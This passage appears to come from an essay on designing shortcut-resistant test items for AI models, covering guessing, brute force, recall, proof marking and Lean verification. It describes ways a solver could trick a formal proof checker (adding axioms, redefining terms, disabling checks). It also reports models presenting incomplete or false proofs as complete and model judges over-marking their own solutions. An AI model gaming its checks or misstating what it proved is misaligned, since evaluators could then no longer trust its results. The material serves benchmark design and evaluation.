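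Part of this work can be automated. *AutoCode* describes a system in which language models write problems and tests. It reports that the tests agreed with the official verdicts nearly 99 percent of the time on problems the system hadn't seen. But the official tests may be weak, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee that the new tests catch every wrong program.

Some contests let the contestants look for weaknesses too. On Codeforces, a large contest site, a contestant can *hack* another's program by submitting an input that makes it fail. Someone with points at stake may think of a case that the setters missed. The site must first check automatically that the input follows the problem's rules. If the check is too loose, an invalid input can make a correct program fail.

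nor wants testers to do the same kind of attacking before the contest, as security specialists do when they try to break into their own systems. Testers should submit quick guesses at a method, and brute-force programs that they have made as fast as possible. If one of these passes, the setters have to find an input that defeats it or prove that it is correct.

Sometimes they find that it is correct. In one contest that nor coordinated, changing the order of the calculations in a brute-force program cut the work to about n/i operations at the i-th step. The total is then

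n/1 + n/2 + n/3 + … + n/n,

which is about 14 million for n = 1,000,000, few enough for the program to finish in time. The setters hadn't intended this solution, but it solves the problem for every input, so it is a shortcut only if the task was specifically meant to test the faster technique.

Even perfect tests don't help if contestants can guess the answer for every input. For example, if the largest possible set with some property always has n/2 members, many contestants will guess this from a few examples. To prevent this, nor suggests asking for the set itself as well as its size, much as ComBench requires models to give an arrangement. A program must then check the set and accept every valid one. In some contests nor has seen, the checking program rejected answers that the problem allowed, which penalizes contestants who reasoned correctly.

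The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a newer contest for high-school students, formally requires tasks to resist shortcuts. Its *Call For Tasks* for 2027 lists "hammer resistance" among the selection criteria, meaning that standard general-purpose methods and brute force shouldn't easily solve a task.

### Trying drafts on AI models

Olympiads seem to have no published rules on whether authors may use AI to write problems or should test their drafts on it. The IMO's rules for proposals don't mention AI, and neither do the USEMO's guidelines or the IOI's *Call for Tasks* for 2026. There also seems to be no public account of an olympiad committee testing its 2026 drafts on models, though a committee could do so privately.

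Olympiads have little need to test draft problems on AI models. Contestants at the IMO sit in a supervised room without computers, so a problem can work well even if every model can solve it. In 2026 an AI system got a perfect score under official IMO judging, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 contestants did as well, so the exam was still hard for people. Testing drafts would also mean sending secret problems to an AI company, unless the committee ran a model on its own computers.

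The AI olympiad instead tested models alongside the contestants. In its 2026 track for AI models, IOAI (2026) released each set of tasks to the companies only when the matching student round began. This kept the tasks secret until then, but the results came too late to help improve the tasks.

Online programming contests are more vulnerable because anyone at home can paste a problem into a chatbot. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) bans contestants on the Japanese site from using generative AI except to translate problems. A Codeforces rule posted by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, limits AI use during rated rounds. These rules apply to contestants, not problem authors. ADIL_VSS, who coordinated a large Codeforces round, points out that the site's rules don't require authors to write problems that models can't solve. Some coordinators still reject problems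 that models can solve, according to a comment on the blog of another user, Um_nik.

*The Anti-LLM Evaluation Report for Codeforces Round 1000 (Div. 2)*, by chromate00, describes how one team of problem setters tested its drafts on OpenAI's o1 before a round in January 2025. The team replaced or rewrote several problems, partly because o1 had solved one of them. In the final check, o1 solved only the easiest problem. From this, chromate00 estimated that o1 would perform at a rating of 911, far below the 1673 that OpenAI had claimed.

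A reader then gave the published problems to o1 and got different results. The model solved the first, fourth and fifth on the first attempt, and later the third. It reasoned for more than seven minutes on one of them, while the original testers had never seen it take more than two. Several people suspected that OpenAI was giving some accounts a weaker version. Whatever the cause, the original testers had measured how o1 behaved with their own accounts and prompts, which was little evidence of what other people could get from it.

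One tester who commented on the post classified such results by whether the model solves the problem immediately, solves it after a few failures, finds the right idea without finishing, or has no idea. The tester considers the third result dangerous because another prompt or a bit of luck may turn it into a solution. A designer who records only right and wrong answers would not distinguish the third result from the fourth.

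These contests also show that a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. In the draft round, o1 failed the opening problem, meant to be the easiest, but solved the third. In the round that ADIL_VSS coordinated, more contestants solved a problem worth 4,500 points than one worth 3,000. The coordinator blamed cheating with language models, which apparently solved the 4,500-point problem more easily.

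### Originality as a defense against recall

Recalling an answer also earns marks without the reasoning, and contests try to prevent it by using new problems.

Olympiads and programming contests rely mostly on people's memories to recognize old problems. Codeforces user nor notes that setters have no collection of all contest problems that they can search by idea, so their only safeguard is to invite many experienced testers with different backgrounds. This helped in the January 2025 Codeforces round, where testers noticed that one draft closely resembled a problem from a Google contest and the setters replaced it. But a problem that looks new to every tester may still be in an obscure paper or an old forum post that a model has trained on.

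In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the problems in two 2025 contests. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems, but for only 1 of the 30 in the harder Harvard–MIT tournament.

Balunovic and colleagues report that the 8 of 30 AIME problems with close matches were mostly among the easier ones and didn't affect the overall results. Later papers make a stronger claim, citing the figure as a sign that models do well on the AIME partly by adapting existing solutions. A model that solves 27 of the 30 problems must have solved at least 19 of the 22 for which the search found no match, so recall can't explain most of its score. A model that solves only nine could have solved eight of them through recall or because they were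 easy, and we can't tell which from the count.

Easy contest problems are the hardest to make original because they must stay close to what students learn in school. *Engaging Students Through Math Competitions* (Bajnok, 2024) describes writing problems for the US contests that lead up to the AIME as highly challenging, even at the beginning levels. Designers of expert items may have a similar problem with questions meant to test a standard method.

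Reusing an old contest is much riskier than having a few similar problems online. To check whether models had trained on old problems, Balunovic and colleagues compared their scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with those of students at the same rank in each year, which accounts for differences in difficulty between the exams. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The researchers concluded that the models had probably trained on the 2024 problems. The gap was much smaller for the Harvard–MIT contest, which is less well known.

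Evaluators test models on new contests, usually within hours or days of the exam. This lets them rely on the contest's own vetting and secrecy, but only once per contest, because the problems are public from then on. A benchmark that evaluators want to reuse for every new model has to stay secret for years.

### What carries over to items for models

In the 2024 blog post about FrontierMath, Chen names three properties that setters usually want in a problem for the IMO or the Putnam, a US contest for undergraduates. The problem should require a creative idea, not just a standard technique. Once solvers have the idea, carrying it out shouldn't take long, because they have only pencil and paper. The problem should also be elementary, so nobody needs specialized theory to understand or solve it.

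FrontierMath keeps the creative idea but reverses the other two properties. It assumes that the solver can run Python and has read a great deal of mathematics, so a problem may need long calculations and advanced theory. Chen argues that this makes short answers workable, because the solver writes an algorithm instead of a proof, as in a programming contest, and the result is easy to check. Chen adds that the algorithm isn't a perfect replacement for a proof.

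Olympiad problems, by contrast, often have answers that are easy to guess, like the 2025 problem about sunny lines. This is harmless at the olympiad, where markers read the proof, but it matters once someone turns the problem into a short-answer item. The olympiad's vetting is still good evidence that the problem is correct and reasonably original, but the designer has to check separately whether solvers can guess the answer.

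The calculation Chen describes helps only if the program needs the creative idea. Programming contests enforce this with time limits. The advice from nor is to set them so that the best unintended program would need about twice the time allowed, while correct programs finish comfortably. FrontierMath's 30-second limit protects less because it applies only to the function the model submits. A model that found the answer earlier by a long search can submit a function that just returns the number.

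FrontierMath also checks only one output, since its functions take no input. A programming contest would run the function on many inputs. For the 2025 olympiad problem about covering a grid with tiles, the misleading formula 4n/3 gives the right answer for a 21 × 21 grid and the wrong one for a 24 × 24 grid. A designer could ask for a function of n and test it on both grid sizes, along with some values of n that aren't multiples of 3. These tests still wouldn't catch a solver who extrapolates the correct formula without a proof.

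Vetting a whole benchmark as carefully as a contest would take a lot of work. The USEMO needs 20 to 30 drafts and at least 10 reviewers to produce six problems. At that rate, a benchmark of 300 problems would need 1,000 to 1,500 drafts and 50 panels of reviewers. Each panel would also add more people who would have to keep the problems secret for as long as the benchmark is in use.

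## Requiring a proof or explanation as well as an answer

Olympiad markers read the argument, so olympiads can use problems whose answers are easy to guess. A benchmark can do the same. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the proof contest that follows the AIME, illustrates the difference this makes. The solver must find every positive whole number k such that, for every n, the sum of the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle is divisible by n + 1.

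Row 2 of the triangle is 1, 2, 1, so the result for n = 2 is (2^k + 2)/3. This is a whole number only when k is even, so no odd k works. A solver who then tries k = 2 and k = 4 on a few rows will correctly guess that every even k works. The hard part is proving it for every row. As a short-answer item, this problem would test very little. But when experts marked proofs by eleven AI models in the first half of 2025, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

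Guessing, eliminating options and extending patterns earn little or nothing when the argument is marked, because none of them produces an argument. A solver without a valid argument can still succeed if the marker accepts an invalid one. The guess rate of a proof item is therefore how often this happens, which depends on who or what marks it.

### The gap between answers and proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt all six USAMO problems four times each. Two people with olympiad experience marked each solution. Seven models averaged under 5 percent, although leading models at the time matched top students on short-answer contests such as the AIME. The best model got 30 percent. Among models released before the problems became public, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 5 percent, scoring about 25 percent.

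The models almost always presented their solutions as complete. They often found a pattern in small cases and claimed without proof that it always held, and o3-mini frequently called essential steps "trivial". Many models also boxed a final answer even when the problem asked only for a proof, because companies often reward models for boxed answers during training. On Problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed only 2.

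The gap closed quickly on contest problems. In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each wrote full solutions to five of the six IMO problems, worth 35 of the 42 points. GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. A jury of language models marked those proofs, and the researchers then reviewed every solution by hand. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but enough to show a change from 30 to 98 percent.

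Right answers with invalid arguments have become less common but still occur. In the physics study of three 2026 models described earlier, about one in six solutions with the right answer contained a false step. Models also still write convincing arguments for false claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test with 87 false research claims built from recent papers, and reports that models frequently claim to prove such statements.

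*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* used ProofGrid, a set of logic tasks in a notation simple enough for software to check, and found a related weakness. Models often wrote proofs containing false steps that they would reject in isolation. This suggests that models write some invalid proofs because they fail to apply knowledge they have.

### Expert marking and First Proof

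First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses research problems and relies on experts to mark the answers. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the first batch in *First Proof*, with ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had solved each in about five pages or less but had never posted the solutions, so a model couldn't look them up. They gave the public a week to try the questions but didn't mark the results, and nobody controlled how much people helped the models. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that, for some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

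The organizers ran the second batch themselves, giving four AI systems ten new problems and up to 24 hours without human help. Thirty mathematicians then reviewed the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had written them (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. When in doubt, referees were to call an error minor only if they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

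Seven of the ten problems received at least one of the two top ratings. Four of the ten could be answered yes or no, which would make them nearly useless as short-answer items, but here a correct guess received no credit without a proof.

The referees noticed that the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Some asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that didn't contain the result. A marker from another field could easily miss these flaws, so the organizers recruited referees from each problem's field.

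Even specialists disagree when they grade proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to turn the second-batch solutions into a test for proof checkers. After dropping one error-prone system, the researchers kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, such as whether a proof was flawless or needed small repairs.

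Mathematicians apply different standards to different kinds of proof, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two of them. Under its olympiad standard, leaving out a nontrivial argument is a substantial fault even if the final answer is right. Under its standard for research proofs, the gap is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it that nobody has shown to fail. The research standard suits readers who can fill in the gap themselves, but a model can get credit under it for a step it couldn't do. Testers who want to know whether the model can do the hard part should therefore use the olympiad standard.

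The third batch, in October, introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, while a blank earned zero. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points from submitting. It should therefore leave the problem blank unless its proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Humanize, a system built on a model with downloadable weights, got none right.

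ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that calls several companies' models and checks their work, had the best result, solving nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. However, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Those changes also make the increase only rough evidence of progress.

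Running GPT-6 Astra on the whole batch cost $36, and running ProofCouncil cost $1,888. About 30 experts met for two days to do the marking, and organizers have to find experts again for every new set of systems.

### Proofs with short answers attached

IMProofBench, led by the mathematician Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, is meant to reduce that work by requiring both a proof and short answers. Schmitt's 2025 plan, *IMProofBench*, gives shortcuts and educated guesses as one reason not to rely on short answers alone. Each problem has a main question, which requires a proof marked out of 100, and subquestions whose answers a program can check. Ideally, a solver would need the full solution to get all the subquestions right.

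In one sample problem, the solver must find a formula for N(g), the number of graphs of a certain kind with exactly three edges, where g is a whole number called the genus. In the subquestions, the solver must give N(3), N(8) and N(1000). A program could count the graphs for small g, but finding N(1000) seems to require the formula.

This doesn't quite work, because a solver could find the formula by engineer's induction. From g = 3 onward, the formula cycles through six polynomials, each with at most four coefficients. A solver who counted the graphs for the first few dozen values of g could fit all 24 coefficients and predict N(1000) without a proof. Marking the answer to the main question would expose this, but Schmitt plans to fall back on the subquestions if marking the proofs is infeasible, and the shortcut would then work again.

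Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) had recruited more than 40 question authors and 13 reviewers for *IMProofBench* by September 2025. The questions are private, and experts still have to read the proofs to verify them fully. Members of the same team later built ProofCouncil.

### Marking by a language model

Marking proofs is harder for a model than matching answers, because it must follow an argument that may differ from the reference solution. Petrov and colleagues tried model marking on their USAMO solutions, giving three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of marking. The table compares average totals out of 42 for some of the solvers.

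| Solver | Human markers | Claude 3.7 as marker | o3-mini as marker | o4-mini as marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

When o3-mini marked its own solutions, it gave them nearly 22 times as many points as the humans did. Its marks also hid the differences between solvers, because solutions worth 1 point and solutions worth 10 both got about 19. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but it favored solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them about 41 percent more points.

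Later markers were much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones but still struggled with partial credit. In Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues' *RefGrader* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro marked solutions to 2025 IMO and USAMO problems in a single pass. Its marks were off by an average of 2.3 points out of 7, compared with 1.9 if every solution had simply been given the average mark. Most of the error came from overrating weak solutions.

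The researchers improved the marking by collecting correct solutions to each problem and having the model find the ones most similar to the solution it was marking. The model then split their approach into its main steps, divided the 7 points among them and used this as the marking scheme. These marks agreed better with the human marks, but the method needs several known solutions. Olympiad forums supply these for contest problems, while a new research problem may have only one.

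*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared model judges with human markers on 1,000 proofs. A proof passed only if all three model judgments were favorable. The models and the human markers disagreed on 121 proofs. The models passed 45 that the humans had failed and failed 76 that the humans had passed.

An error rate of 45 in 1,000 understates the risk, because only invalid proofs can be wrongly accepted. If the humans had failed half of the proofs, the judges would have accepted 9 percent of the bad ones. However, 32 of the 45 had human marks of 4 or 5 out of 7. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such a proof up to a passing 6 or down to a 1. Only 13 of the 1,000 were much weaker proofs that the judges accepted. When a stronger model reviewed 40 of the disputed cases, it agreed with the judges in 45 percent of them.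 Many of the disputes were about questions such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

A false statement in the item is a bigger danger. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a university-level problem that asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement about networks, although one direction of the statement was false. Some solvers spotted the error and gave a counterexample, and the model judges took marks off for not following the instructions. On a false statement in algebra, human markers gave the submitted "proofs" zero, while model judges rewarded them. Designers who use a model judge therefore need to make sure the statement is true, since the judge may not detect the error.

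Models may also share blind spots, so adding more of them helps less than expected. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, entered a system built from NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the 2026 IMO. Official markers gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than gold required. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32. Both gave too much credit on the same two problems, where the official markers awarded one point each. This small error came from proofs that the system had selected because its own verifiers rated them highly.

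Using a cheap judge to grade proofs can be worse than not grading them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) considered building its benchmark from proof problems but used problems with final answers instead, because strong judges were too expensive and cheaper ones were either inaccurate or biased toward certain models.

### Formal proof and FrontierMath Erdős

A proof written in Lean needs no judge because Lean checks it automatically. FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open conjectures described earlier, requires such proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open. A model gets the conjecture as a Lean statement and has 72 hours and a $300 budget to prove or disprove it.

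Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list several ways a solver could still try to trick the software. A submission could prove a different theorem with a similar name, or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. It could declare the conjecture as an axiom, or run code that turns off part of the checking. The benchmark blocks these tricks with Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof outside the model's reach. Accepting a false proof would therefore require a bug in Lean's core, in Comparator or in the protected environment where Comparator runs.

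None of this helps if the trusted statement is wrong. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so the claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is false in Lean, where 0 − 1 equals 0. If a conjecture contained this mistake, a model could "disprove" it by trying n = 0, and Comparator would accept the result.

The original wording can be ambiguous too. In earlier work on Erdős problems, an AI agent disproved a statement about the "density" of a set under one reading of the word and proved it under another. The statement is still open under a third reading.

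A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in a report on OpenAI's Lean proofs. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI acknowledges that errors may remain and has sought further expert review.

Requiring a formal proof also excludes some good work. A model may find a correct argument but run out of budget while translating it into Lean. The benchmark gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians might regard that as the definitive result.

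GPT-6 Astra's two solutions in the main test cost $218 and $247. In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, it settled three more of the 68, including one Erdős posed in 1931. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. A low score on this benchmark therefore partly reflects the $300 limit and the work of formalizing.

### Programs that check an object

The answer to some problems is an object, such as a graph or a set of numbers, that is hard to find but easy to test. Each problem in Epoch AI's collection of open problems has a custom program, or *verifier*, that tests answers. A solver can find the object by any method and doesn't have to explain it. This is fair when the object itself is what mathematicians want.

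A weakness of some verifiers is that they accept less than a proof. Epoch AI allows programs that look for strong numerical evidence. For example, a program can test a method for quickly factoring certain large integers on a selection of them, but passing the test doesn't prove that the method always works. Epoch AI considers it essentially certain that anything passing its tests is interesting, and has a mathematician confirm each solution before counting it.

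HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems, goes further and accepts an exact formula for some problems if its value matches a known number to high precision. That is the same evidence a solver has after recognizing (π ln 2)/8 from its decimals, and HorizonMath treats such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. Because a model could also submit the decimals themselves, or code that calculates them, HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers, which brings back the risk of a mistaken judge.

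Verifiers are hard to write, and in July Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have failed to recognize correct solutions. It also estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, often because the object they ask for may not exist. A model that fails one of these problems may still have reasoned well.

### What a valid proof leaves open

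A valid proof establishes the theorem without showing how the solver found the argument. Problem 2 of First Proof's second batch adapted a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had published in 2025. He changed the setting so that a model couldn't simply cite the theorem. Before the test, he predicted that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

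Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's proof into the new setting. Some copied the proof's terminology and labels without crediting it, but the referees still judged the mathematics correct. Translating a difficult proof takes skill, but much less than inventing one, and a mark for correctness doesn't distinguish between them. First Proof now scores attribution separately and records in advance how novel and difficult its authors think each problem is, which makes such cases easier to interpret.

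Using open problems makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE, the model had instead found published papers that Bloom didn't know about. Overlooked solutions are less likely for the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, most of which mathematicians have studied closely for decades. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solvable with a small, overlooked change to an existing method.

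A proof can also come from a very long search. The Nemotron system began each IMO problem by writing 384 candidate proofs, and it generated about 707 million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, before it found the six proofs it submitted. The official markers saw only those six. Whether the search matters depends on what testers want to predict. A laboratory that can afford the search still gets a correct proof, but a mathematician who asks for one quick attempt may get a much worse one.

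Testers can learn a little about how a model reached its answer by repeating the test. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the Erdős conjectures in all six attempts, and an initial examination found three distinct arguments among the six proofs. A model reciting a single memorized proof would probably have given the same argument each time.

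## Checking an item for shortcuts before it is used

Marking proofs is expensive, so most items will still require only a short answer. But writers can find many shortcuts before an item is used by trying to get the correct answer to a draft without the intended reasoning.

Suppose the draft is "In how many ways can dominoes cover a 2 by 10 board?", with the options 72, 89, 96 and 120. Each domino covers two neighboring squares. The intended reasoning starts at the right-hand end of the board. Either one upright domino fills the last column, leaving a 2 by 9 board, or two flat dominoes fill the last two columns, leaving a 2 by 8 board. The number of coverings, or *tilings*, is the sum of the numbers for those two shorter boards. A 2 by 1 board has one tiling and a 2 by 2 board has two, so the counts for lengths 1 to 10 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and 89. These are Fibonacci numbers,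 a famous sequence in which each term is the sum of the two before it.

### A checking procedure

A test-builder can follow these steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort. Whenever a step finds a shortcut, the writer repairs the item and starts again.

1. Hide part of the item and see whether models still give the key.
2. Show the whole item, but make the model answer immediately, without written working.
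3. Ask for a ranked list of guesses.
4. Run a script that computes small cases and extrapolates from them.
5. Give an expert who hasn't seen the solution 15 minutes to find the answer by any means.
6. Change the item and compare how models do on the variants.
7. Read solutions that reached the key.

For steps 4 and 5, the attacker should have the same tools as the models that will take the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can use up to a million tokens per problem and run Python repeatedly, for up to 30 seconds each time, with libraries for algebra and networks already installed. An attacker who can't find a shortcut by hand may find one immediately with these tools.

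### Hidden parts, immediate answers and ranked guesses

With the stem hidden, a solver sees only 72, 89, 96 and 120. Anyone who knows the Fibonacci numbers may notice that 89 is the only Fibonacci number on the list. It is also the only odd number. The writer can fix this by using 34, 55 and 144 as distractors, since they are also Fibonacci numbers and a solver who miscounts the columns by one or two would get one of them.

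A short-answer item has no options to show, so the tester hides a condition in the stem instead. If solvers give the key as often without the condition as with it, they don't need the condition. But a model can also guess what was hidden. If the tester blanked out the word "dominoes", a model would probably still answer 89, because dominoes are the usual pieces in this kind of puzzle. That would show that the item is well known, which is also worth finding out.

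Having a model answer an item immediately shows whether the model needs written reasoning to solve it. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Qwen-7B, a small model, solved 17 percent of the competition problems in MATH without written reasoning and 84 percent with it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college subjects, its score rose only from 74 to 79 percent. Such a small gain is fine in a test of knowledge, but a writer who sees one on an item meant to require multi-step reasoning should look at the item again.

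The check works best with hard items and weaker models. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to answer at once after their written reasoning was erased. They still solved a third of MATH-500, a sample of MATH, but no AIME problems. If one of those models immediately gave the right answer to a new item of AIME difficulty, the writer should suspect a shortcut. The same answer from GPT-6 Astra would be much weaker evidence of one, because that model can do so much reasoning without writing it down. Testers should therefore include a weaker model, although even a weak model may remember that the answer to the domino item is 89.

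Asking a model for a ranked list of guesses can reveal a weak item that a single answer would miss. Suppose the key is 89, and the model's top guess is 100 with 89 second. A tester who asks for one answer will get 100 and the item will look safe, but a list of ten ranked guesses will show the key in second place. Over a batch of a few hundred items, the share with the key in first place estimates the guess rate for one attempt, and the share with the key anywhere in the list estimates the rate for ten attempts.

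### Patterns and programs

A script can test for engineer's induction. It counts the tilings of the six smallest boards by trying every arrangement, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. It then fits a recurrence to the first four counts, as a solver can for boards with three rows, and finds that each count is the sum of the two before it. The rule correctly predicts the next two counts, 8 and 13, so the script uses it to extend the sequence to 89. The item fails the check because the script reaches 89 without any reasoning about how dominoes fit together at the end of a board.

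Writers often respond by asking for a bigger number, which prevents guessing but doesn't stop the script. A 2 by 200 board has a 42-digit number of tilings, and the script can compute it with 190 more additions.

Changing the rule does more to block the shortcut. Suppose that at most six dominoes may stand upright. The six smallest boards have at most six columns, so the rule excludes none of their tilings and the script still gets 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. On the 2 by 10 board, flat dominoes always come in stacked pairs, so the number of upright ones is even. The rule excludes the one tiling with ten upright dominoes and the nine tilings with eight, so the answer is 79 instead of 89. On the 2 by 200 board, the right answer is 1,434,094,961, while extending the pattern gives a 42-digit number.

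A script that checks more boards would find that the pattern breaks at seven columns, where there are 20 tilings instead of 21. It could then fit a longer recurrence, with 14 coefficients, to the first 28 boards. A programmer could also skip the extrapolation and use a standard technique for many such puzzles, which is to count the tilings column by column while tracking how many upright dominoes each partial tiling has used. The table shows which attacks earn the mark on each version.

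| Version of the item | Options without the stem | Pattern from six small boards | Column-by-column program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 10, with the original options | Works | Works | Works |
| 2 by 10, no options | Not available | Works | Works |
| 2 by 200, no options | Not available | Works | Works |
| 2 by 200, at most six upright | Not available | Fails | Works |
| Any version, proof required | Fails | Fails | Fails |

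The version with the changed rule is good enough for testing programming, but to test whether a model can make an argument about tilings, the writer has to forbid code or ask for the argument.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewrote hard competition problems to see whether models could adapt. They found that many could be "trivially solved by writing a brute-force search program", so they forbade code.

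An expert may find shortcuts that nobody thought to put in a script. The tester should reward the right answer however the expert gets it, and then ask how they got it. With the domino item, most mathematicians would sketch the first four boards, recognize the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5 and have the answer in a minute. If the writer expects the intended solution to a harder item to take five hours and an expert has the answer in 15 minutes, either there is a shortcut or the writer has badly misjudged the difficulty.

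### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a probability g of hitting the key, and n independent attempts all fail. The chance of this is (1 − g)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on g is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

g = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

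Ten failures therefore prove little, since the upper limit on the guess rate is still 26 percent by the exact formula. A hundred failures lower the limit to 3 percent. To show that an item meets FrontierMath's standard of less than 1 percent, a tester needs 299 failures in a row. If one of 300 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent, and the tester needs about 475 attempts in total, with no further success, to get it below 1 percent.

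These attempts should be guesses. A model that attempts the item normally may succeed by doing the intended reasoning, and that success is not evidence of how often guessing works. Testers can prevent this by withholding information needed to solve the item or by making the model answer without writing out any steps.

The limit also applies only to the attack the tester tried. If a model always guesses 100 for the domino item, it will fail all 300 trials, and the formula will put its guess rate below 1 percent. Another model that recognizes the Fibonacci pattern will answer 89 every time. Taking more samples from the first model only makes the tester surer about that model. To learn more about the item, the tester has to change the model, the prompt or the tools.

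The choice of test models can affect whether an item appears solvable. Epoch AI pooled its FrontierMath records from 2025 and found that ChatGPT Agent, the only model with a web search tool, had solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in 111 runs. Those solutions weren't necessarily shortcuts, but a tester who had relied on the other models would have concluded that models couldn't solve the 14 problems.

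GPT-5 failed each of Epoch AI's ten unsolved problems 100 more times, which puts its chance of solving a given problem on each attempt below about 3 percent. The 32 earlier failures on each problem don't count toward this estimate, because Epoch AI chose the problems based on those failures. A model can fail many times and still have a small chance of success. Epoch AI notes that if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving the problem once.

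Testing each of 300 items 300 times would take 90,000 attempts. The tester can instead try each item once and pool the results. If all 300 attempts fail, the *average* guess rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This holds even if some items are easier to guess than others, because for a given average, uneven guess rates make it less likely that every attempt fails.

A low average guessing rate doesn't show that every item is hard to guess. If three of the 300 items can be guessed half the time and the rest never, the average is 0.5 percent, and there is a one-in-eight chance that a single attempt at each item will expose none of the three weak ones. Testers should therefore pool attempts across items to check a set as a whole, and make 300 attempts at a single item only if it looked suspicious in another check.

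They should also pool the attempts rather than the limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining separate limits compounds their pessimism. For example, if ten attempts at each of 300 items all fail, the limit on each item's guess rate is 26 percent, and averaging those limits still gives 26 percent. Pooling the 3,000 failed attempts gives a limit of 0.1 percent for the average guess rate.

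### What variants can show

The simplest variant changes a number. A model that has only memorized the original answer, 89, will fail on a 2 by 12 board, which has 233 tilings. A model that extends the Fibonacci pattern will get both boards right, so this variant detects recall but not engineer's induction.

Huang and colleagues made such changes, mostly numerical, to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94 percent on the originals and 95 percent on the variants, while GPT-4o fell from 67 to 62 percent. Most of the losses were on problems from the part of MATH that developers are allowed to train on. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, fell from 32 to 7 percent on those problems but did not fall on the part reserved for testing. This pattern is good evidence of memorized answers or solutions.

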